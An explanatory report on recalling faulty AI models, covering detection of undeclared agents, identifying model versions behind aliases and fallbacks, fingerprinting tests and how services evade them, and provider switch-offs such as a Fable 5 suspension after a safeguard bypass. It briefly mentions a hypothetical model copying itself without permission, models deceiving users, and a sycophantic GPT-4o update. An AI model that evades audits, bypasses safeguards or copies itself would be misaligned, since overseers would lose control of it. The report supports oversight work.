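The test used 12 synthetic agents, most of which connected to a real AI service with an invalid key and ran harmless commands. It also included nine ordinary workloads for comparison. Three of these were "behavioral twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Everything ran five times, and an agent counted as found if a detector caught it in most of the runs.

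| Detection method | Agents found, out of 12 | Ordinary workloads wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Programs of certain common types that have a web connection and run commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that has a web connection and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

A search by program name found the commercial tools installed on the laptop, but it did not work for homemade agents. The two methods based on behavior flagged every twin, because an agent and its twin behave identically. Agent Detector could tell an agent from its twin because it also checks which service a program connects to.

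The program's perfect score overstates how well it works, as Canale and Soulis say. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. They had also corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. Most importantly, it looked for each agent within seconds of the agent starting, when the traces were fresh.

Longer tests gave weaker results. Canale and Soulis scanned for one agent at 40 random moments while it worked and found it only 15 times, because it closed its connection between calls. They also ran agents that kept a connection open to four AI services that share addresses with other websites. Agent Detector could identify such a service only while the laptop still had the DNS look-up cached, which was never longer than five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss these agents. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one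 inside a virtual Linux system on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

These results suggest that a team should treat a match from a device scan as good evidence that an agent is present, and an empty result as weak evidence that none is. The test doesn't show what share of real agents the program would find across a whole company. Canale and Soulis propose a field study to measure this.

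### Estimating how many uses are missing

Without good tests, a team can still estimate how much it has missed by comparing two of its own searches. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Let n1 be the number of uses that the first search finds, n2 the number that the second finds, and m the number that both find. Then:

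estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the insurer finds 120 uses in its logs and 90 by scanning code, with 60 uses appearing in both. The code scan found 60 of the 120 uses in the logs, or half. If it also found half of all uses, the total is twice 90, or 180. Together, the two searches found 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different uses, so about 30 are still missing.

This number is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. The usual formula for random error gives a likely range of about 160 to 200 for the total, so 10 to 50 uses could be missing.

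The team also has to match the two lists correctly. A log entry might contain a server's address while the code scan gives a file name, and someone has to work out that both belong to the same program. If the team missed 10 of the 60 matches, m would fall to 50 and the estimated total would rise to 216. The team would think it had found 160 uses and was missing 56, almost twice as many missing as before. The two searches should also cover the same period, because a program that ended last spring could appear in old logs but not in a scan of today's code.

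The method mainly assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a use found by one search is no more likely than the remaining uses to be found by the other. In practice, some uses are easy to find in several ways. A program that runs all day on a company server leaves many entries in the logs, and its code is probably in the company's files. A script that someone runs once a month on a private laptop may not appear in either place.

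When two searches tend to catch the same uses, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low. If the insurer had 240 uses, independent searches that found 120 and 90 would share about 45. With an overlap of 60, the team would believe it was missing 30 uses when it was missing 90. Searches that tend to catch different uses make the estimate too high.

A team can reduce this error by choosing searches that depend on different traces. Proxy logs and DNS records would be a poor pair, since both tend to miss a laptop that is away from the office network. Expense claims and code scans would probably be a better pair. But uses that are easy to find with one search will often still be easy to find with the other, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

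The estimate excludes uses that neither search can detect. If the insurer also had 50 products whose vendors call models from their own servers, its true total would be 230 instead of 180, but the logs and the code scan would find the same uses and the estimate would not change. The insurer would have to count those products separately, by keeping a list of vendors that have not yet told it which models they use.

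## Finding out which model version a tool runs

After a search, the insurer has a list of uses and perhaps an owner for each, but it still has to find out which model version each use relies on. The quickest evidence is a name, which may be in the program's code, in the response from the model's provider or in a reply from the vendor. Names can be misleading, though, and some tools don't reveal one, so researchers have developed tests that try to identify a model from its answers alone.

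### What a model name guarantees

Google has four kinds of names for its Gemini models. A stable name, such as gemini-3.5-flash, points to one model that "usually" doesn't change. A preview name also points to one model, but Google can withdraw that model with two weeks' notice. Google doesn't promise that experimental names will be stable. A "latest" name switches to each new release, even an experimental one, and Google emails customers two weeks before the switch. A copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that gemini-flash-latest switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, the day that model came out. If the insurance employee's script used this name, the warning would probably go to the private email address linked to the personal API key.

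OpenAI's model names are harder to interpret. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, though nothing in the name shows this. OpenAI's changelog dates each change to chat-latest but doesn't name the new snapshot, so a customer who knows when a program made a request still can't tell from the changelog which weights produced the response. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name for that model under snapshots and aliases. If OpenAI updated the model's weights without changing the name, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant, a customer's records would look the same before and after.

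It can also be hard to find out when an alias switched to a new snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. The reply listed the snapshot each alias pointed to at the time but gave no dates.

On Microsoft's Azure, a program calls a deployment, which is a connection to a model that the customer sets up and names. According to Microsoft, the customer can set a deployment to upgrade to each new default version, to upgrade only when its current version retires, or never to upgrade, in which case it stops working when that version retires. Zairi (2026), in *Responses API returning deployment name instead of model name*, described a deployment called gpt-5-01 that ran the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Azure's older Completions API returned that dated version in its responses, but the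 newer Responses API returned only "gpt-5-01". A Microsoft moderator confirmed that this was deliberate and advised recording the version when creating a deployment. That record goes out of date if the deployment upgrades automatically, so a recall team should look up the current version in Azure's portal or through its list of deployments.

A model's ID can also differ between hosts, and even between two services from the same company, which makes the model harder to search for. On Amazon Bedrock, a program can request Claude Fable 5.2 as global.anthropic.claude-fable-5-2. Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Anthropic's own IDs (AWS's *Available models*). A team could search for the part that all the IDs share, but it would have to check what comes after each match. A search for claude-fable-5 also finds claude-fable-5-1 and claude-fable-5-2, so a team that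 acted on every match could remove three versions when it meant to remove one.

### Routers and fallbacks

Some programs call one model and get an answer from another. Microsoft's model router, for example, selects a model for each request. Its November 2025 version can choose from 18 models by Microsoft's count, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. Customers have to deploy only the Claude models separately, so a list of the insurer's deployments might include the router but omit most of the models it can choose from.

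Responses from Microsoft's router include the name of the model that answered, and the names of OpenAI's models include a date. Microsoft's list of the router's pool of models gives no version date for the DeepSeek, Llama and Grok models. Microsoft fixes the pool for each version of the router, but a customer who has turned on automatic updates gets the new pool with the new router. InfoQ (2026) reports that, since an update in August, the default configuration accepts changes to the pool as they arrive.

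A fallback sends a request to a second model when the first fails to answer. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, separate programs that can block a request, alongside many of its recent models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a programmer can have the API retry a blocked request on another Claude model. The programmer can list up to three fallback models or write "default" to let Anthropic choose.

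The "default" fallback setting could cause a recall to miss a model. Suppose Claude Opus 4.8 turned out to be unsafe, and the insurer had a program that requested Fable 5 with default fallbacks. The program's code would not contain the name Opus 4.8, and Anthropic does not publish which fallback it uses for each model. The insurer would have to check the responses, which include the name of the model that answered.

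Even then, it would have to read the right part of the response. When a program receives an answer piece by piece and the first model is blocked partway through, the opening message names the model the program requested, and a later entry names the fallback model. After one fallback, Anthropic may also send the rest of the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. These later responses still name the model but lack the usual marker of a switch.

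Chat users can be switched to another model without writing any code. In Claude's apps, Anthropic switches models by default when a classifier flags a message sent to Opus 5. OpenAI has sent suspicious Codex requests to the older GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026). One user who had asked for GPT-5.3-Codex found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in a log (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*). These fallbacks tend to lead to older models, so an organization that believes it has stopped using an old version may still be getting answers from it.

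### Asking the vendor

When a model is embedded in a vendor's product, only the vendor has the responses, but the customer may have the vendor's list of subprocessors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must get the customer's permission before adding a subprocessor. If the vendor already has general permission, it must tell the customer about the change so that the customer can object.

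Such a list names companies, so an entry for Anthropic would cover every Claude model, and switching versions would not require a new entry. A vendor that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers may not have to add anyone, because the model's developer never receives the data.

To be useful in a recall, a contract would have to require the vendor to disclose the exact model ID, the host, any fallback models and the models any router can choose from, and to keep a dated log of changes. The vendor would find it harder to keep a promise of advance notice, because it depends on notice from the model provider. A vendor that uses a "latest" Gemini name gets two weeks' notice, and OpenAI promises only to update chat-latest regularly.

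The vendor's answer should also name the base model if the product uses a derived one. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's own staff with noticing, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company. A customer on Cursor's forum wrote that the evidence was a model name, which users had found through the web address where the software sent its requests (*Share your experience with Composer 2!*).

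Cursor then confirmed it. One of its executives said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Willison (2026) reproduced a statement from Moonshot saying that Cursor used Kimi through another company, Fireworks, under an authorized commercial partnership. A list of Cursor's subprocessors would therefore have been more likely to name Fireworks than Moonshot.

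As the forum customer pointed out, Kimi's public license requires products above a certain size to display Kimi's name prominently. The license didn't lead to disclosure at launch, perhaps because the commercial agreement had replaced it. If Moonshot had found a dangerous fault in Kimi K2.5 that week, Composer 2's customers would have had no reason to think it concerned them. A derived model may or may not keep its parent's faults, but nobody can check without knowing which model the parent is.

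### Fingerprints and resellers

A vendor may also be wrong about which model its tool runs, if it bought access from a reseller that supplies a different one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested three of them on eight models each, using two methods.

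LLMmap is a fingerprinting method that sends chosen prompts to a tool and compares the answers with a database of answers from known models. The closest match is the likely model.

The other, Model Equality Testing (MET), starts from one suspected model. The tester collects answers from that model and from the service, then calculates how much the two sets of text differ. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the sets and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce a difference that large, the tester concludes that the service is not giving the suspected model's usual answers.

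In the LLMmap test, 11 of the 24 services matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" services looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Some mismatches were between versions, such as two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash services that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues checked both methods on six services that they set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. They used 100 queries per service for LLMmap and a separate set of 600 requests for MET. In one service, they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the Gemini results are the most relevant to a recall.

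| Error | LLMmap | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Honest services wrongly flagged, all families | 3% | 4.7% |
| Swapped models missed, all families | 5% | 18.7% |
| Honest Gemini service wrongly flagged | 2% | 5% |
| Swap of Gemini 2.0 Flash for 2.5 Flash missed | 6% | 21% |

If 24 services all ran the models they advertised, fewer than one would be expected to fail at LLMmap's error rate, so the 11 failures are strong evidence that some resellers substitute models. The evidence that LLMmap can tell model versions apart is weaker, because it comes from one pair of Gemini models, which probably differ more than two snapshots released a few weeks apart.

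The correct model can also perform worse than expected. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official fingerprint but scored about 37 percent on a set of medical questions, compared with 84 percent for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money. Poor performance is therefore not good evidence that a tool's model version has changed.

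### Scoring answers against the weights

A tester who has the suspected model's weights can measure how likely that model would have been to write each answer. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed such a test to catch services that replace only some of their answers. It has four steps:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the suspected model locally and score how improbable each answer is under it.
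3. Adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, by choosing the value that brings the total score closest to zero. This removes much of the difference that an honest host's settings can cause.
4. Count the answers that still score above 3. If there are too many, another model probably wrote some of them.

The score for an answer is:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The sums run over the answer's tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, s is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the suspected model gave it. H is the expected surprisal at that point, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. If the suspected model wrote the answer, the score should be near zero and only rarely above 3.

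To set a limit on the number of high-scoring answers, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers in 200. They then tried the test on real services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. On 26 ordinary honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9 percent of audits. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

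The next table shows how often the test caught a service that answered 10 percent of its requests with something other than Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
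| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

With 400 requests, the figures for the outside provider's copy of the previous release rose to 62 and 93 percent. But the same release from the developer's platform was still almost undetectable in long answers, even when it produced a quarter of them. How a company runs a model can apparently hide the difference between two versions.

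Most recalls would concern a tool that uses one version all the time, but Mei and colleagues did not test a complete swap. Detection mostly improved as the share of replaced answers grew. However, a complete swap would affect every answer, so the temperature adjustment might absorb part of the difference.

Hidden instructions are a bigger problem for embedded models because vendors' products routinely add them. One service that added instructions to every request failed 79 percent of audits with short answers and 99 percent with long ones, though it was supposed to be running the right model. A test that compared the "Summarize" button with a bad version could therefore wrongly conclude that the button doesn't run that version.

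### How a service can evade the tests

LLMmap's prompts are unusual enough to recognize. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest service could detect such prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The paper proposes a test that uses ordinary prompts instead. But when Mei and colleagues adapted that test to allow for hosts' different settings, it detected none of the services that replaced 10 percent of short answers. They also cite research showing that a service can imitate another model's fingerprint.

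*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for its words, give stronger evidence of which model is running than text does, when a service provides them. GPT-6 Astra does not provide them. A reseller that profits from using a cheaper model has a reason to use these tricks that an honest vendor lacks.

### Testing for a shared ancestor

Other tests look for the parent of a derived model. The method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to a model and its suspected parent and counts how often their outputs agree. It does the same with unrelated control models to measure how much agreement arises by chance. If the two models agree significantly more often than that, one probably derives from the other. This works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. Composer 2 had far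 more additional training than an ordinary fine-tuned model, so its parent would be harder to identify this way.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and tries to find all of a model's ancestors. Its benchmark contains 455 models spanning up to three generations, but none has more than 3 billion parameters, and most vendors would use far larger models.

A tester who has the weights of both models can get stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether two models began training from separate random starting points. The tests confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. But they don't detect that a model was trained on another's outputs, so a recall that relied on them would miss such models.

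A developer can also use its training records to identify its model. Models tend to memorize text seen late in training better than text seen early, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this pattern to recognize a derived model or text it generated. Testing from generated text alone requires a lot of text. An outsider would also need to know the order of at least some of the training data, which developers may not want to disclose.

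### Which methods can separate two versions

| Method | What the tester needs | Can it separate versions of one family? |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in the response | The full response | Yes, if the name is exact and the service is honest |
| LLMmap | Freedom to choose prompts, and answers from each possible version | Often, in one test of two Gemini models |
| MET | Answers from the suspected version to the same prompts | Less reliably |
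| API-TAIL | The suspected version's weights | Sometimes, depending on the host |
| Derivation tests | Outputs, weights or training records, depending on the test | Mostly no, since sister versions can share an ancestor |

All the tests are better at telling model families apart than versions. Their errors also have different consequences in a recall than in a check on a reseller. Someone checking a reseller wants to know whether the service runs the advertised model, while a recall team wants to know whether a tool runs the bad one. If the test fails to detect that a tool runs a different model from the bad one, the team will wrongly suspect a sound tool.

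Suppose the insurer has 80 tools that each run one of two versions, and five of them run the bad one. If the error rates from the Gemini test applied, LLMmap would probably find all five and wrongly flag four or five of the other 75. MET would also probably find all five, but it would wrongly flag about 16. The insurer could use either list to decide which vendors to call first, but not to justify switching off every tool on it.

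The insurer couldn't run these tests on the "Summarize" button in the usual way, because the button accepts a claim and returns a summary. The vendor could run them, but reading the model name in its own logs would be faster. The tests are more useful to a vendor that doubts its reseller, or to a provider that wants to check a suspicious service. A provider could also score answers that customers send in, so that customers could benefit from API-TAIL without having the weights.

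LLMmap and MET also need sample answers from the bad version, which customers can't collect once the provider has disabled it. The provider would have to save a set beforehand and release it with the recall notice. Otherwise, customers would have to collect their own while the version was still running, before they had any reason to suspect it.

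## Switching a model off at the provider

Identifying the version behind every tool takes time, and some vendors may never answer when asked. The provider of a hosted model can skip much of this work by switching the version off. If the hosts cooperate, every program that calls that version stops getting answers from it, including programs nobody has recorded. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two new models within hours of receiving a government order.

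### Measures short of a switch-off

A provider can also restrict a model without removing it. The 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues sorts the options into five classes. The table shows how each would affect the insurer's two undeclared uses, the "Summarize" button and the script with a personal API key.

| Class | Examples | "Summarize" button | Employee's script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Stops for all the vendor's customers if the provider blocks the vendor | Stops if the provider blocks the employee's account |
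| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | May fail at busy times | Little effect if it runs rarely |
| Limits on capability | Filter dangerous outputs, or reduce how much text the model can take in | Works except when a request hits the limit | The same |
| Limits on use | Forbid high-stakes applications | Stops only if the provider learns what the button is for | Stops only if the provider learns what the script is for |
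| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its servers or delete it | Stops, or switches to another model | Stops |

A provider can combine these measures. For example, it could keep a model available to emergency services and move everyone else to an older one. Milder measures do less harm to customers, but some require information the provider doesn't have. O'Brien and colleagues note that people who use a model through someone else's product are harder to identify, and that restricting them may require identity checks and data sharing between companies.

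The framework also covers who may decide to shut a model down. In one of its invented scenarios, a model's API shuts down automatically for all but a few essential customers when users mark more than 3 percent of responses as unsatisfactory. Because it is the middle of the night, the head of the security team then orders a full shutdown without waking the chief executive. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

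### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday night Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, told US officials that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Sources quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export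 controls on latest AI models* disagreed in a similar way. One said that Anthropic had brushed off the government's concerns, and another said that it had never refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the US, including Anthropic employees.

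The government's letter asked for a limit on some users, the first class in the framework. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone, which is the last class in the framework.

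Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at about 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m. AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", as recorded in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. The notices show when the companies made their announcements, so they are weaker evidence of a complete switch-off than a check of every host's servers would be.

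### What users and vendors saw

New sessions moved to another model, running sessions ended, and API calls returned errors. For people who used Fable 5 through another company's product, the effect depended on how that company handled the loss.

GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, which had offered the model in ten places, including several code editors, a website and a phone app (GitHub, 2026). Other Claude models stayed available. Business customers were well placed to know whether they were affected, because an administrator had to turn Fable 5 on before they could use it.

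In Notion's office software, Fable 5 became unavailable in people's personal agents, while custom agents that had been using it switched to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* shows that these changes lasted almost 19 days. Notion announced them on its status page, but someone who used a colleague's custom agent and never read that page might not have noticed the switch.

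When a model is suspended, the same service can return errors to some programs and substitute another model for others. LLM Gateway, which passes customers' requests to many models, once suspended Fable 5 over what it called "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic". Programs that requested Fable 5 by name got an error stating that the model was no longer available, according to LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*. Programs that let the gateway choose a model kept working because the gateway excluded Fable 5 from its options.

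If the insurer's two undeclared uses had relied on Fable 5, both would have ended that Friday night without anyone at the insurer having to find them. The script would have failed the next time it ran, which could have been weeks later if it ran once a month. Its author might then have asked for help, which would have alerted the insurer to the script. The "Summarize" button might have kept working on a substitute model, and the insurer could then have remained unaware that it had ever used Fable 5.

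That could matter even after the switch-off, because the summaries the bad model has already written stay in the claim files. If the fault corrupts the model's work, the insurer has to find and check those summaries. Switching the model off doesn't help with this, and it may remove people's reason to look for them.

The substitute may also have the same fault, especially if it is an earlier model from the same provider. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing previous versions too when it is unclear whether reverting to one would fix the problem. In their scenario of the overnight shutdown, the company refuses to restore earlier models until it has tested them for the same behavior. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute for Fable 5 because the government was concerned about abilities that older models were thought to lack. It might be a poor substitute if the concern were a flaw in how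 Anthropic trains all its models.

Restoring the model went less smoothly than removing it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own services on July 1, and access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft followed soon after, according to *Fable’s return and fallout*. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* reports that calls to one Bedrock interface still failed with a message that the model did not exist, and that another call failed with an error related to data-retention settings. A failed test call is therefore weak evidence that a recall has worked, since the model may still be available through a different interface or to an account with different settings.

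### Was the danger real?

Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The letter did not explain why these two models were so risky. Almost a week later, the government had still given no official explanation, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post, and a bipartisan group of House members wrote to demand one. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

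In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. It said the bypass consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic also disagreed that such a finding should be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

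The published evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the size of the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had also signed a letter supporting its position. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system normally ask.

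The government may still have had a reasonable case for a short pause while someone checked, because on June 11 nobody outside Amazon could have known how minor the bypass was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company set its thresholds for such decisions in advance, so that it doesn't have to negotiate them by phone in an afternoon.

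Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The government withdrew the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

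The episode ended with a limit on capability, the third class in the framework, after customers had gone more than two weeks without the model. Because the model was called Fable 5 both before and after the fix, an organization that wanted to review what the model had done before the fix would need the dates of use as well as the name.

### What Anthropic has promised since

*Redeploying Fable 5* also sets out what Anthropic will do about bypasses that people find after release. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a shared scale for how severe a bypass is. The draft has four criteria:

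- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

For the most severe bypasses, such as one that someone is already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic commits to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a 24-hour team to watch the main channels for reporting bypasses. It also promises to notify the government of significant bypasses and share the new safeguards so officials can test them.

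These commitments are useful for a recall, but Anthropic does not name a level of severity at which it would switch a model off, and it does not promise to tell vendors which of their customers' work may be affected. The scale measures how much a bypass helps an attacker, so it would be of little use for assessing a model that deceives its users or acts against instructions when no attacker is involved.

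### Rolling back GPT-4o and retiring it

OpenAI's removal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 better shows how a provider acts when the problem is the model's behavior. No government was involved, and OpenAI agreed that the problem was serious. The rollback took several times longer than the Fable 5 switch-off, but ChatGPT kept working throughout.

Later OpenAI had much more trouble removing GPT-4o altogether. It took the model out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

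Retirement is different from a recall, since OpenAI was replacing an old product and had no urgent safety reason to refuse users who wanted to keep it. But the protests suggest that if a model is recalled for flattery or for encouraging dependence, the people most affected by the fault may be the ones who most want to keep the model. User complaints would then be a bad measure of whether the recall was right.

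How long a model has been out probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. Fable 5 had also been out for three days, while GPT-4o had been in use for more than a year. The three quick removals don't show how well a provider could switch off a model that thousands of vendors had built into their products.

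### Copies that the provider can't reach

The largest limit on a switch-off is published weights, because the developer can withdraw the official page and warn people but can't stop the copies they have downloaded. Published weights also limit what switching off a closed model can achieve. One of the eight models that matched Fable 5 on the exploit task was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. If the danger had been that one ability, switching off Fable 5 would have left it available in other models.

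A provider also cannot switch off copies on a customer's isolated network. The Pentagon runs Claude on classified systems, and in 2026 Anthropic had to explain in court what it could do to those copies when it challenged the separate military ban on Claude. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to Ramasamy, Anthropic's staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model, and the company can supply an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Ramasamy added that Anthropic cannot see what military users type.

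Anthropic repeated the point to a federal appeals court in April, saying that it no longer has access to Claude once the Defense Department has deployed it (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). It had a strong interest in saying so, because the government had argued that it could interfere with military operations. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the court upheld the ban in September. But the company's technical account is plausible, since a classified network that let an outside company change its software at will would be badly designed.

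If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in one of those versions, it could only tell the Pentagon and offer a replacement. Someone inside the Pentagon would have to find and remove the copies. Anthropic couldn't apply milder measures on its own either, because a new classifier like the one that fixed Fable 5 would be an update that needed the same approvals. A private customer that runs a model on its own isolated servers could present the same problem, unless its contract gave the provider access.

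Stolen weights are the worst case, because the provider may not know who has them. O'Brien and colleagues consider theft by outsiders, copying a model by querying it repeatedly, and the hypothetical case of a model that copies itself to other computers without permission. They write that the original developer would probably have no control over copies a model made of itself.

Cloud companies can still provide a partial remedy when weights are stolen or published, because large models need a lot of computing power and most large-scale AI use takes place in these companies' data centers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that they check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, such as a new customer who wants more than 1,000 chips for three months, and shut down dangerous uses when the authorities alert them. This could stop someone from offering a stolen model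 to millions of people, but it wouldn't find a small model on the insurer's own computers.

### Does a central switch make inventories unnecessary?

The Fable 5 case gives some support to the view that customers need not keep detailed records of hosted models. Anthropic and its hosts ended access in hours without needing a list from anyone. An inventory would have missed some uses, and its owner would have had to contact people on a Friday night. For the narrow purpose of stopping a hosted model quickly, switching it off at the provider is clearly better than any inventory described so far.

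The argument fails for copies outside the provider's control, and switching off a bad model doesn't help find work it has already done. The argument also depends on the provider using the switch. O'Brien and colleagues expect providers to hesitate, because a shutdown can break customers' products, drive those customers to competitors and expose the provider to legal claims. In some industries, losing a model could itself lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse as more organizations use models for more sensitive work.

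As a simplified example, suppose a model would cause $1 billion of harm if it is dangerous and left on, while switching it off would cost $100 million in broken products and lost business. Counting everyone's losses, the provider should switch it off if the chance of danger is above 10 percent, because 10 percent of $1 billion is $100 million. But if the provider would have to pay for only $200 million of the harm and would bear the whole cost of the shutdown, it would save money by waiting until the chance of danger passes 50 percent.

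Customers can lower that number by preparing. If enough of them know where they use the model and have tested a replacement, the cost of the shutdown might fall to $50 million, which would lower the provider's threshold from 50 to 25 percent. The switch works without inventories, but they make it cheaper to use. Willing (2026) drew a similar lesson for customers in the trade article *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, calling the Fable 5 suspension a warning for companies about planning for the loss of a model.

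It is hard to say how much such costs influenced Anthropic. The company had filed confidentially to go public, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But it believed the danger was minor, and later tests mostly support that view. A clear test of the influence of costs would need a provider that accepted the danger was real and had to decide whether to cut off customers who depended on the model.

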